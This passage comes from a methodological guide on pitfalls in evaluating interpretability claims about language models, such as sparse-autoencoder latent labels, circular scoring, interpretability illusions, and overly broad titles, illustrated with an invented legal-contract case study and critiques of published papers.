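A dose-response curve shows the effect of removing a fraction $\alpha$ of the latent's contribution, $x' = x - \alpha z_i v_i$, as $\alpha$ increases in steps. If the team's accuracy goes from 84 to 81, 78, 74 and 71 percent as $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1 in quarters, small and fairly natural changes already have an effect. If accuracy stays at 84 until $\alpha$ reaches 3 and then collapses, the intervention has probably pushed the model into a state it never normally reaches. Accuracy can also jump even when the intervention is sound, because an answer flips only when the logits cross, so the curve should show logit difference as well. A smooth curve doesn't prove that the mechanism is natural, since the misleading direction in Makelov and colleagues' toy network would give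 a perfectly straight line.

If zero ablation has a large effect and mean ablation has none, as in the toy case, the activation probably supplies a constant, and the paper should say so instead of averaging the two results. If the effect is similar under all three replacement types, the choice of replacement is no longer a serious objection.

Most of these experiments can be run during the rebuttal period, because they need no training. Ablating 100 matched latents on 1,000 clauses takes 100,000 runs of the model on short texts. This is the first experiment for the legal team to add, since the team already keeps the error term and has no other way to interpret its 13-point drop. If ablating a matched latent lowers the score by 2 points on average and ablating a hand-picked latent for "shall" lowers it by 3, the team can write that removing latent 7,041 at layer 12 impairs the model's judgement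 of duties far more than removing comparable latents does. If ablating the latent for "shall" lowers the score by 12 points, the team has to remove the word "obligation" from its claim.

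## Labels tested on the evidence that produced them

The team based the name "legal obligations" for latent 7,041 on twenty passages, then scored the name on the same passages, so a wrong name that fit them would also have scored well. An ablation can show that the latent affects how the model judges duties, but not that the name is right.

Four different overlaps can cause this problem.

| What the team reuses | How it happens | What a high score may mean |
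|---|---|---|
| The examples | It picks the best latent on 50 clauses and reports the accuracy on those 50 | The latent was lucky |
| The kind of passage | It describes a latent from its strongest activations and scores the description on similar ones | The description fits only those passages |
| The language model | One model writes the description and judges it | The writer and the judge make the same mistake |
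| The studied model's answers | It trains a probe on labels that this model supplied | The probe predicts the model's opinions, including wrong ones |

### The luckiest of 10,000 latents

Take 25 clauses that impose duties and 25 that grant permissions, and suppose that each of 10,000 latents is on or off at random for every clause. A latent's number of correct answers $X$ then behaves like the number of heads in 50 coin tosses, with a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 3.5. The chance that the best latent gets at least $c$ right is

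$$P(\text{best} \ge c) = 1 - \bigl(1 - P(X \ge c)\bigr)^{10{,}000}$$

A single latent unrelated to duties has about a 1 in 6,500 chance of getting 38 or more of 50 clauses right, but the best of 10,000 such latents does so 78 percent of the time. On average, the best latent gets 38.3 right, or 77 percent. Its expected accuracy on 50 new clauses is only 50 percent, because its first score was high by chance.

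With 200 clauses, the best random latent would reach only about 64 percent. If the team searched 10,000 latents in each of 24 layers, the best score on 50 clauses would rise from 77 to 81 percent. Real latents offer fewer chances of a high score by luck, since many don't activate on any of the 50 clauses and score exactly 50 percent.

The usual fix is to choose the latent on one set of clauses and report its accuracy on another. This works unless the team compares several latents on the second set and reports the best one. The invented team chose its latent on 1,000 clauses, too many for luck to explain 91 percent accuracy, so reusing them probably inflated the score by no more than a point or two, a much smaller problem than the one with the latent's description.

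### How a description gets its score

*Simulation* is the oldest of the common scoring methods. In OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues applied it to all 307,200 neurons of a GPT-2 model. GPT-4 described each neuron from passages marked with the neuron's activity, then used the description to predict the activity on each token of unmarked passages. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity.

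*Detection* is an easier test. In the version that EleutherAI published in July 2024, researchers sort a latent's active passages by activation strength into ten equal groups and draw five from each. They add 20 random passages on which the latent is inactive. The judge receives the latent's description and five passages at a time, and predicts which passages activate the latent. The score is balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on active and inactive passages, so a judge that always answers "active" scores 50 percent. A judge that correctly identifies 40 of the 50 active passages and 19 of the 20 inactive ones scores $(0.80 + 0.95)/2$, or about 88 percent.

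In *fuzzing*, the judge checks highlighted tokens instead of whole passages. EleutherAI draws seven active passages from each strength group. It highlights the tokens that activate the latent in five of these passages and a similar number of other tokens in the remaining two.

Comparing detection and fuzzing scores can reveal what a description leaves out. The description "text from contracts" could do well on detection, but it doesn't help the judge choose between highlighted words. Conversely, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) note in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* that a description naming the right token but not its context can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection. They also estimate that scoring 100,000 latents with Llama 70B costs about $590 by detection and $680 by fuzzing, compared with at least $3,600 by simulation.

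### High scores for descriptions that are too broad

EleutherAI gives the example of a latent that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word *stop*" covers every activation, so it has perfect recall, but its precision is low because it also fits many passages where the latent is inactive. The description "*stop* after *don't*" has perfect precision but misses every activation after "won't".

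Precision and recall swap values depending on whether the description is used to predict the latent's activity or the latent is used to detect what the description names. Suppose a test set contains 400 clauses that impose duties, and latent 7,041 is active on 100 of them, all containing "shall", and on nothing else. The description "legal obligations" predicts the latent's activity with 100 percent recall and 25 percent precision, while the latent detects obligations with 100 percent precision and 25 percent recall. Both 25 percent scores result from the 300 clauses that impose duties but don't activate the latent.

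Random passages rarely reveal this. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, consider a neuron that is active only on "2000" but has the description "years 2000 and 2001". Bills and colleagues' score used five passages with strong activations and five random ones. It can expose the error only if "2001" turns up in a random passage. If $p$ is the share of passages containing "2001", the chance of that is

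$$1 - (1-p)^5 \approx 5p$$

If one passage in a thousand is of this kind, the error would go undetected 99.5 percent of the time, even though half of the description's predictions are wrong. Using 20 random passages improves detection only somewhat.

SAEs can also create gaps of their own through *feature absorption*, which Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues named in *A is for Absorption* (2024). Suppose an SAE has a general latent for duties and a specific one for "shall pay". Both should activate on "shall pay", but training favors having few active latents, so the specific latent may learn a direction that includes the general one, and the general latent then fails to activate. Someone who reads the general latent's top-activating passages would still label it "duties", and nothing in them would show that it misses one of the most common kinds of duty.

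Paulo, Mallen and colleagues found that descriptions written from a latent's strongest activations were concise and useful for ruling out passages where the latent was inactive, but matched fewer of the passages where it was weakly active. Descriptions written from a random sample of active passages covered more of the active passages, though some became too vague. Testing descriptions only on the passages that activate the latent most strongly would not reveal this trade-off.

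### The same neuron in four text collections

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed that the choice of text can determine how a neuron is described. They ran 624,712 sentences through BERT, drawn from Quora questions, two collections of Wikipedia text and a collection of novels. For a given neuron in the last layer, they read the ten sentences in each collection that activated it most.

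On Quora, neuron 221 seemed to respond to questions about the meaning of songs. Its top sentences in one Wikipedia collection described events on particular dates, and those in the novels described people taking things out of coats, pockets and briefcases. A researcher who had only one of these collections would have found a clear and convincing description of the neuron.

Two annotators looked for a pattern in each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it was a top ten or a random draw.

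| Source of the ten sentences | Both saw a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 20 of 25 | 2 | 3 |
| Random directions | 27 of 33 | 6 | 0 |
| Random sentences | 4 of 29 | 11 | 14 |

Random directions did as well as neurons at producing clear patterns among their top sentences, so such a pattern is no evidence that a neuron is special. In about half of the random draws, at least one annotator saw a meaningless pattern, which is a good reason to use two annotators.

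Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron across the four collections. They report annotating 25 neurons, but the counts for the separate collections add up to 25, so they may have counted the same neuron once for each collection in which they annotated it. If so, the average comes from fewer than 25 neurons.

The paper attributes the illusion to the geometry of BERT's activations. Each collection of sentences occupies its own region, and similar sentences lie close together. The sentences furthest along almost any direction are therefore similar to each other within a collection, but the kind of sentence differs from one collection to another.

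*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) answers this objection for its own neurons in two ways. It studies neurons that predict one specific next token, which should behave more consistently, and it draws each neuron's top passages from at least two parts of the Pile, a large mixed collection of text. The first point is reasonable, but the second is weaker because nine passages of legal text and one of program code would meet that condition. The paper concedes that a neuron's strongest activations might all come from one kind of text. Repeating the description separately on each part, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did, would be a direct test.

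SAE latents may be less prone to the illusion than BERT's neurons, but the legal team can't assume so because it has looked only at contracts. Van der Ben and colleagues also found that scores for single latents change between text collections, so another score from contracts wouldn't be enough to tell.

### Checking 300 of GPT-4's best descriptions

Huang and colleagues tested how far a high simulation score can be trusted. They randomly sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 descriptions by Bills and colleagues that had scored at least 0.8. For each description, GPT-3.5 listed 20 matching words or phrases and put them in sentences, and the researchers tested whether the neuron was active on those words or phrases. They also searched a large collection of text for tokens that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 decide whether the description covered them. They checked the resulting test sentences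 by hand and found over 95 percent valid.

The descriptions had an average precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50. One neuron described as responding to days of the week was active on "Wednesday" and "Philadelphia" but not on "Thursday". Across these 300 descriptions, the GPT-4 score had a correlation of −0.1 with the new score, partly because the GPT-4 scores were all between 0.8 and 1, a range too narrow to show much correlation.

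The test is harsh in one respect, because it counts a neuron as active at any activation above zero. OpenAI had claimed only that such descriptions account for most of a neuron's "top-activating behavior", and warned that they might do badly on unfamiliar text. A higher threshold would probably raise recall, but it would lower precision, because neurons would count as active on fewer of the sentences that fit their descriptions.

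Huang and colleagues then tested whether the described neurons had the expected effect on the model. In one type of task, the model continues "The year after 2023 is". If certain neurons represent the year, replacing their values with those from a prompt about 2000 should change the answer to 2001. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their descriptions did about as well as randomly chosen ones. Neurons in the same layers chosen because their activity tracked the relevant words did much better, so the descriptions were a poor guide to which neurons to edit.

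### Writers and judges that already know the answer

When GPT-4 both writes and judges a description, it may interpret an ambiguous phrase the same way both times. The description then scores well, even if a person would read it differently. Over 30 percent of Bills and colleagues' descriptions contain the phrase "related to", and Huang and colleagues ask whether "pizza and related food items" includes all Italian food or only ingredients.

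Using models from two companies doesn't guarantee independence. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built a research agent on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and gave it six circuits that earlier studies had explained. The agent proposed hypotheses about each component, ran experiments and wrote a description, which GPT-5 matched to one of the explanations in the original study. The agent seemed competitive with the human researchers. It made 6,382 tool calls, about 14 per component, but did no better overall than Claude given a fixed set of results to read once.

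The researchers asked Claude what it knew about the "John and Mary" circuit, without letting it run anything. It listed attention heads by layer and number and described what each one did. GPT-5 also showed signs of remembering the circuit. None of this was obvious from the agent's work, because Claude hadn't mentioned recognizing the task, mostly avoided the original paper's vocabulary and still made mistakes. An imperfect score therefore doesn't rule out memorization.

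Haklay and colleagues mixed scrambled results into the real ones to see how much the Claude agent relied on its experiments. The agent's performance fell substantially once more than 70 percent of the results were scrambled, so memory can't fully explain how well it did. Below that level, performance barely changed, either because the agent was drawing on memory or because it could still identify the real results.

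The human answers were also uncertain. An earlier study had labelled one head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", but on 150 passages from the Pile, the head attended most to the previous token only 42 percent of the time. An agent that described this head more accurately would have lost marks for not matching the label.

### Labels from the model under study

Suppose the legal team can't afford a lawyer, so it asks the language model it is studying whether each clause imposes a duty. It trains a probe on layer 12 to predict the answers, and the probe is right 95 percent of the time. But the model itself judges only 84 percent of clauses correctly. The probe's accuracy on the true labels could be anywhere from 79 to 89 percent, depending on where it disagrees with the model. If the two make their errors independently, it is

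$$0.95 \times 0.84 + 0.05 \times 0.16 \approx 0.81$$

The high score is also less surprising than it looks, because the model computes its answers from its own activations. A probe that reads the activations at the token just before the answer may only detect that the model is about to output "yes".

The model's own answers are the right labels if the team wants to predict what the model will answer. In that case, the model's mistakes belong in the data, and the team should take activations from before the question appears or say that the probe detects a decision the model has already made. Labels from another model don't cause the same circularity. Huang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to test descriptions of GPT-2 neurons, but still checked its output by hand.

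### Breaking the circle

Authors often reply that they scored the description on held-out passages. Holding passages out keeps the judge from seeing the same sentences again, but the wrong description will still score well if the new passages are also contracts full of "shall". The team needs clauses that distinguish between the possible descriptions, and it should label them before looking at the latent's activity. That includes deciding whether "shall not sublet" counts as a duty.

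In the original (invented) data, 450 of the 500 duties contained "shall", as did 20 of the 500 other clauses. The team now collects 250 new clauses of each type below:

| Clause | Example | Latent active |
|---|---|---|
| Duty with "shall" | The tenant shall pay rent | 96% |
| Duty without it | The tenant must pay rent | 8% |
| No duty, with "shall" | The tenant shall be entitled to park | 90% |
| No duty, without it | The tenant may park | 2% |

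At these rates, the latent classifies 91 percent of the original clauses correctly but only 53 percent of the new ones, so "the word *shall*" is the better description.

A different judge helps most when the team crosses writers with judges. Suppose descriptions by model A score 0.86 when A judges them and 0.80 when B does, while descriptions by B score 0.84 with B and 0.78 with A. Each model scores its own descriptions higher than the other model does, and the average advantage is

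$$\frac{(0.86 + 0.84) - (0.80 + 0.78)}{2} = 0.06$$

If B replaced A as the only judge, A's labels would score lower, but the drop wouldn't show whether B was stricter overall or A had scored its own labels too generously.

Human ratings can show whether a judge's scores agree with people's judgments. In Paulo, Mallen and colleagues' study, people rated how well 81 descriptions fitted about 700 passages. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation scores and 0.59 with detection scores. But people shown only contracts would accept the label "legal obligations" as readily as a language model would, so human raters need better passages too.

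Researchers can also test a latent without using a description of it. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) show a judge four passages that activate a latent and one *intruder* that activates only other latents. Guessing finds the intruder 20 percent of the time. People found it 64 percent of the time across 105 latents, and 78 percent when the passages came from the strongest activations. Claude Sonnet 3.5's scores had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the human scores. Paulo and Belrose did the human ratings themselves, but without knowing how strong the activations were.

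Their faster method uses an embedding model to turn each passage into a vector, then checks whether an active passage lies closer to other active passages than to silent ones. Its scores correlated at 0.78 with the human intruder scores, but only at 0.42 before they fine-tuned the embedding model on latents that had already scored well on fuzzing and detection. Those latents came from a different language model, so no test data leaked, but the new method may have picked up some of the biases of fuzzing and detection.

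Intruder detection tests whether a latent's passages have something recognizable in common, but it doesn't identify what that is. Latent 7,041 would easily pass if the test mixed four of its contract clauses with a recipe. Finding the intruder would be much better evidence for the label "obligation" if the intruder were a contract clause that uses "shall" to grant a permission.

Haklay and colleagues' alternative also avoids written labels. They swap the weights of two attention heads and measure how much the model's predictions change. If two heads do the same job, swapping them should change little. They score a grouping of heads from −1 to 1 by how much more interchangeable each head is with its own group than with other groups. For the "John and Mary" circuit in GPT-2 small, the published groups scored 0.21, random groups averaged −0.28 and the agent's groups averaged 0.03. In the Pythia-160M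 version, though, the score was almost unrelated to how well a grouping matched the published one. The method also can't detect when a coherent group has the wrong name.

Causal tests check a description against the model's behaviour. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues amplify a latent while the model writes, then measure how much the resulting text helps a judge predict the description. They compare interventions of equal strength, because a strong enough intervention can make any model repeat itself, which is trivial to describe. Latents with low fuzzing scores tended to do slightly better on this test. One latent made the model produce words about reputation, although its inputs had no simple pattern. A low fuzzing score may therefore mean that the description covers the latent's inputs when it should cover its effects on the output, and a high score is weak evidence of what the latent does.

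### Description scores and steering

The flaws in these scores would matter less if the readable latents were also the useful ones. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* tested this on 90 SAEs, covering three language models, five SAE designs and six levels of sparsity. The researchers averaged description scores over 1,000 latents from each SAE, then steered the model with 100 of those latents and rated the results as in AxBench.

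They compared the two rankings with Kendall's $\tau$. For every pair of SAEs, it asks whether the one with better descriptions also steers better. Ignoring ties,

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs that agree} - \text{pairs that disagree}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

The correlation between the SAEs' description scores and their steering scores was 0.298, with a 95 percent interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Given two of these SAEs, picking the one with the better description score would identify the better one for steering about 65 percent of the time. Sparsity may explain part of this correlation, since it could affect both scores. Among SAEs with similar sparsity, the average correlation was 0.17, and its interval included zero.

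Even 0.298 may be too high, because both scores depend on the latent's description. The concept that each latent had to produce came from that description, so a wrong description could lower both scores. Each SAE was also tested on a different set of concepts, some probably easier than others.

$\tau$ fell to 0.08 when the researchers selected latents for their effect on next-token confidence. The paper concludes that interpretability is at best irrelevant for the most effective steering latents. The analysis doesn't quite test that, because it still uses each SAE's average description score rather than the scores of the selected latents. The researchers also tried several subsets of latents for each SAE and kept the one that steered best, which favours subsets that did well by chance unless they score the chosen subset again on new prompts.

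The abstract reports that this selection method improved steering by 52.52 percent over the best existing method. That figure is the difference between the two methods' percentage gains over unselected latents, averaged over the three models. Comparing their scores directly gives an improvement of about 30 percent. The study still supports measuring steering itself when a team wants an SAE for that purpose, because the description score is a weak substitute.

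### Overlaps that do no harm

Using the same data twice doesn't necessarily make an evaluation circular. SAEs are often trained on the same text that researchers later use to describe their latents, but the training never involves the descriptions. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues found that the scores differed little between the SAE's training text and another collection.

The source of a hypothesis doesn't matter either. The legal team can read the top twenty passages, ask a language model for ideas and change the description ten times, as long as it tests the final version on clauses from contracts it didn't use to develop the description.

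A paper that only compares two SAEs can often use the same model to write and judge the labels, because any inflation in the scores cancels out if it is equal for both SAEs. The inflation may differ if one SAE has many more single-token latents, as SAEs trained on random models do, so the paper should compare similar kinds of latents or have a second model rescore a sample from each SAE.

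## Claims wider than the experiments

The title "Language Models Use a Concept of Legal Obligation" still claims too much, even if the legal team trains with more seeds, runs every control and accepts that latent 7,041 responds to the word "shall". The team could change the title or spend months repeating the work on other models.

### The parts of scope

A claim can go beyond its evidence in several ways, so a reviewer who writes only that "the scope is unclear" tells the authors little about what to fix.

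| Part of scope | What the team tested | What the title implies |
|---|---|---|
| Models | One model with 24 layers | Language models in general |
| Layers | Layer 12 | The model as a whole |
| Data | English contracts, mostly with "shall" | Obligation in any wording or language |
| Latents | One, the best of 16,384 | A unit that any careful study would find |
| Kind of conclusion | A drop in accuracy after one ablation | The model normally relies on the concept |

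Testing three sizes of model from one family is closer to testing one case than three, because the models usually share a design and much of their training data.

How a team picks the latents it shows matters as much as how many it shows. If it picks 12 good latents by hand from a dictionary of 16,384, readers learn that at least 12 good ones exist but nothing about the rest. If it instead draws 100 at random and finds accurate descriptions for 70, the share of the whole dictionary that can be accurately described is probably between 60 and 78 percent.

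The last row of the table causes the most confusion. A *descriptive* conclusion covers what researchers found in the latents and texts they examined. A *predictive* conclusion extends the pattern to latents or texts they haven't examined, so they have to make the prediction before looking. A *causal* conclusion is that changing the latent changes the output, and supporting it requires an intervention. "The model represents obligation" could mean any of these, and authors who write it may not have decided which they mean.

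### Rewriting one sentence

The team can narrow its title one part at a time.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Language models use a concept of legal obligation. |
| Name the model | One 24-layer language model uses a concept of legal obligation. |
| Name the data | One 24-layer language model uses a concept of legal obligation when it judges English contract clauses. |
| Name the layer and the latent | When it judges English contract clauses, one 24-layer language model uses a latent at layer 12 that represents legal obligation. |
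| Describe what activates the latent | When it judges English contract clauses, one 24-layer language model uses a latent at layer 12 that is active mainly on "shall". |
| Replace "uses" with the measurement | Removing a layer-12 latent that is active mainly on "shall" lowers one 24-layer language model's accuracy on English contract clauses from 84 to 71 percent. |

The last version is accurate but too long for a title. "A Latent for 'Shall' Affects How One Language Model Judges Contracts" would work if removing comparable latents does much less damage. The team should add to the abstract that it chose the latent from 16,384 candidates in a single SAE.

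Results from several unrelated models would justify the plural "language models" in the original title, and a latent that also responded to "must pay" but not to "shall be entitled to" would justify "obligation". Adding "may" would make the title sound more cautious without narrowing its scope, because "Language models may use a concept of legal obligation" still covers every language model.

### InterPLM and its public review

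Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, trained SAEs on ESM-2, a language model that reads amino acid sequences. They compared the latents with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database of proteins annotated by experts. Up to 2,548 latents per layer matched a concept, covering up to 143 concepts, while up to 46 single neurons per layer matched, covering up to 15. SAEs trained on ESM-2 with randomized weights had latents for individual amino acids but none for complex biological concepts.

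The first version of *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, November 2024) concludes that protein language models in general "encode rich, interpretable representations of protein biology", but its experiments covered only the smallest ESM-2 model, with 8 million parameters.

In a public review on PREreview, a site for reviewing preprints, researchers raise this gap. They are mostly positive and praise the comparisons with neurons and randomized embeddings. But they describe the results as evidence about ESM-2-8M "(and perhaps protein language models more broadly)", a narrower reading than the paper's. Three of their questions concern scope.

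They ask why Simon and Zou didn't use a larger ESM-2. They cite a study in which ESM-2 models improved up to 150 million parameters, but larger ones did worse on downstream tasks, so a result from the smallest model might not carry over to larger models in any simple way.

They also ask, as a minor point, why the detailed analysis focuses on layer 4 when layer 5 seems to have more latents that match a concept. Simon and Zou had trained SAEs on all six layers and counted the matches in each. Only the worked examples come mostly from layer 4, a choice they say they made for consistency and clarity. This choice affects which examples readers see but not the counts, and a sentence of explanation would answer the reviewers' question.

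The question about sequence search is harder to answer. One latent activates on a conserved position in a short pattern called a Nudix box. Swiss-Prot listed the pattern for all but one of the proteins that strongly activated this latent. Simon and Zou looked up the exception in InterPro, another database, and found a Nudix motif listed for it. The reviewers ask whether a search with BLAST, the usual tool for finding similar sequences, would have led to the same annotation, and whether TrEMBL, which contains automatic annotations, already had it.

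The InterPro entry confirms the motif, so the example is good evidence that this latent detects Nudix boxes. But the entry also means that someone had already found the motif by other means, so the example doesn't show that SAEs find annotations other tools miss.

The abstract of a later version of *InterPLM* adds an ESM-2 model with 650 million parameters and reports that this model captures "substantially more" interpretable concepts. This partly answers the question about size, although two sizes can't show whether the number of concepts peaks somewhere between them. The new abstract replaces the exact counts with "thousands" of latents and "hundreds" of concepts. It doesn't mention the choice of layer or sequence search, and it still presents the latents as a way to fill in missing annotations and draws its conclusion about protein language models in general. The larger model may not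 be a response to the review, because Simon and Zou had already named model size as a subject for future work.

Other limits on scope lie in the measurements:

- Each SAE has 10,240 latents and each layer only 320 neurons. The 2,548 latents are 25 percent of their total and the 46 neurons are 14 percent, so a latent is less than twice as likely as a neuron to match a concept. The raw counts differ by a factor of 55. The gap between 143 and 15 concepts is more impressive, though having 32 times as many candidates helps there too.
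- One latent activates on just two positions in tyrosine recombinase domains, which are hundreds of amino acids long. Its ordinary recall is 0.011. Simon and Zou count a domain as found if the latent activates anywhere in it, which raises recall to 1.0. This is reasonable for the claim that a latent marks such domains, but not for the claim that it shows where they begin and end.
- The abstract says that the latents "enable targeted steering of protein sequence generation". The main experiment used three latents to raise the probability of one amino acid, glycine, in a sequence seven positions long. The reviewers asked how steering would work for something more complicated, such as a family of kinases, and Simon and Zou themselves call for more research on how far it extends.

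### Whether SAEs find canonical units

A negative claim can also be too broad. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its members don't break down into smaller parts). They tested completeness and atomicity in separate experiments.

To test whether an SAE was complete, they used *stitching*, which adds latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the added latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. Testing every combination would take too long, so they called a latent novel if its cosine similarity with the closest direction in the smaller SAE was below 0.7 for GPT-2 or 0.4 for Gemma. In a GPT-2 SAE with 1,536 latents, 657 (43 percent) were novel compared with an SAE of 768. One responds to "make sure", and its cosine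 similarity with its nearest counterparts in the smaller SAE is only about 0.3.

Larger SAEs may have the opposite fault of combining separate properties in one latent. If a model represents three colours and three shapes, an SAE with six latents can give each property its own latent, but it must activate two for a blue square. An SAE with nine latents can give each combination its own and activate only one. Training rewards sparsity, so it favours the nine combinations over the six properties.

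Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a *meta-SAE*, an SAE whose training data are the decoder directions of another SAE. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents, called meta-latents, and rebuilt each of the 49,152 decoder directions from about four of them. The meta-latents for the "Einstein" direction included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

The meta-SAE explained 55 percent of the variance in the directions. The best four of 2,304 random directions would explain less than a tenth, so chance can't account for the result. But almost half of the variance remains unexplained, and some of it could be specific to Einstein. The decomposition is also descriptive, and it would take an intervention to show that the language model itself handles Einstein as a combination of those parts.

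How well all this supports the title depends on how one reads it. Two language models are enough to refute the idea that SAEs can be relied on to find canonical units, because one clear failure would do. They aren't enough to show that no SAE of any size or design could succeed. Leask and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only two models and no very large SAEs, and that they don't know whether canonical units exist. (They varied the size of the dictionary. The finding by Paulo and Belrose that SAEs of the same size differ between seeds is separate evidence against uniqueness.)

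The ICLR 2025 submission of *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* introduced BatchTopK and called it "the state-of-the-art SAE architecture" at a fixed average sparsity. BatchTopK fixes the average number of active latents over a batch of inputs instead of the number for each input. In the paper's own experiments on Gemma, it reconstructed activations better than JumpReLU at every setting but preserved the model's predictions better only at the sparsest one.

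In the published paper, Leask and colleagues still use BatchTopK but no longer claim it as a contribution, and they cite a separate paper for it. The title, the main conclusion about canonical units and the stated limit of two models are the same in both versions.

### Two explanations of how networks learn group operations

Even when researchers name the model and data exactly, the kind of conclusion they draw can be too broad. One such dispute concerns small networks trained on group operations. A group is a set of elements that combine by fixed rules, such as the shuffles of five cards, where one shuffle followed by another always equals some single shuffle. The network receives two elements and must output their combination.

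Chughtai and colleagues proposed that such networks assign a matrix to each element, multiply the matrices, and use the trace of the result (the sum of its diagonal entries) to score possible answers. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) used the same set-up and found no evidence that the network multiplies matrices, except in a special case where each matrix is a single number. It explained the network with *cosets*, which are groupings of the elements. For example, all the shuffles that move the first card to the third position form one coset. A network can work out where the first card ends up by tracking cosets, without any matrices.

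Much of the evidence fits both accounts. Let $P_a$ be the 5 × 5 table of zeros and ones that records where shuffle $a$ sends each card. Then

$$\operatorname{tr}\bigl(P_a^{-1}P_b\bigr) = \text{number of cards that } a \text{ and } b \text{ put in the same position}$$

A network that counts matching positions therefore gives the same scores as one that multiplies matrices and takes the trace. (Chughtai and colleagues' account uses matrices that don't split into smaller blocks, which in this example lowers every score by one and leaves the ranking unchanged.) Ablations don't distinguish the accounts either. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* agrees with Chughtai and colleagues that the weights in question are essential to the network's performance, but disagrees about what those weights compute.

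Both explanations had passed peer review before a paper by Wilson Wu and colleagues reconciled them. Until then, there was stronger evidence that the network's scores follow the traces than that the network multiplies matrices. A reviewer can often expose this kind of gap by asking which result would have been different if the network used another mechanism.

### An audit of causal assumptions

A causal conclusion depends on assumptions, such as the assumption that an intervention doesn't activate a normally inactive pathway. In their *Position* paper, Lin and Liu checked whether authors state these assumptions. They also counted papers that use a validation score, such as a circuit's faithfulness, to support a causal claim without saying what must be true for the score to support it.

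| | Sample of 10 | Sample of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Coders | One | Two |
| Material | Abstract and main text | Title, abstract, method, venue and year |
| Papers with a section on causal assumptions | 0 | 0 |
| Papers that substitute a score for assumptions | 5, plus 3 in part | 19 or 26, depending on how disagreements are settled |

The zero in the right-hand column is almost uninformative because the coders of the 30 papers read only abstracts, and an abstract can't contain a separate section on assumptions. Lin and Liu acknowledge that the coders didn't read the full texts, yet they present the missing sections as their robust finding. The evidence for that finding comes from the ten papers for which someone searched the main text.

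Lin and Liu chose those ten papers deliberately and don't claim to show how common the problem is. Even if a random sample of ten had contained no such section, about one in four papers overall could still have one. Six of the ten discussed their assumptions in part, but the audit found no complete and explicit list in any of them.

The coders also agreed only weakly on whether a paper discloses its assumptions, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). A further recoding had a kappa of only 0.08 with the earlier labels. Lin and Liu argue that the low agreement shows how unclear the papers are. That may be part of the reason, but vague coding rules or too little text to judge from would also lower agreement.

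They also read too much into the work of Leask and colleagues, arguing that if no canonical set of units exists, an SAE's decomposition is arbitrary and attributing causal effects to single features is unjustified. Leask and colleagues drew the milder conclusion that researchers should choose a dictionary size to suit the task. The legal team doesn't need a canonical list to measure the effect of removing one latent. It would need one only to say that it had found *the* unit the model uses.

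Lin and Liu propose a remedy that doesn't depend on their counts. They say authors should state whether a claim is causal, name the method that supports it, list the assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion changes if an assumption fails. The legal team could write that it assumes accuracy measures how well the model judges duties, and that if the ablation only makes the model say "no" more often, the claim narrows to an effect on how often it says "yes". These two statements would be more informative to a reviewer than a general paragraph on limitations. Authors who don't want to defend a causal claim can make a descriptive one, as long as they also avoid verbs like "uses" and "drives".

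### Casper's criticism of Anthropic

In May 2024 Anthropic published a study of SAEs trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. Casper (2024), in *EIS XIII*, objected to statements such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models". He called these motte-and-bailey claims, in which authors state something broad and retreat to something narrower when challenged. In his view, the evidence consisted of hand-picked examples, and the study didn't compare SAEs with other ways of changing a model's behaviour. He added that peer review normally limits such problems and that Anthropic doesn't take part in it.

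Casper had published ten predictions about the study beforehand, each with a probability $p$, and judged that three came true. His scoring rule gives $1-p$ for each thing the study did and $-p$ for each thing it didn't. The total was −0.74, so the probabilities must have added up to 3.74. The study "underperformed" his expectations by less than one of the ten predictions.

Several commenters on the post defended Anthropic, though no reply is presented as coming from the company. One pointed out that Anthropic's researchers had openly said how much remained unsolved. Commenters blamed the venture capital firm a16z for telling governments that the problem of interpreting AI models was solved. Casper called these points "basically fair", but maintained that broad sentences contribute to such misunderstandings and that it is reasonable to ask authors to guard against misuse of their words.

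Another commenter argued that learning whether the method works on a large model was valuable in itself, particularly because independent researchers couldn't run that experiment. Someone else asked whether the steering examples counted as a practical task. Casper answered that a proper test would compare SAEs with other editing methods on a list of edits chosen before anyone looked at the latents.

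One commenter examined a latent that Anthropic had described as representing the danger of advanced AI, and found that some passages that activated it only weakly were still plainly about that subject. The commenter acknowledged that the printed example was cherry-picked. If the pattern is common, though, the description would fit the latent's strongest activations, but the latent would be a poor detector because no threshold above zero would reliably catch the relevant passages.

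Casper has the better argument about the quoted sentence. A study of one model supports the narrower claim that "SAEs found many interpretable features in Claude 3 Sonnet", and listing limitations further down doesn't help much when other people quote the headline. He also suspects that "safety washing" (presenting work as safety research for the sake of reputation) explains Anthropic's approach, but broad sentences and missing baselines are weak evidence about motives.

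### The case-study defence

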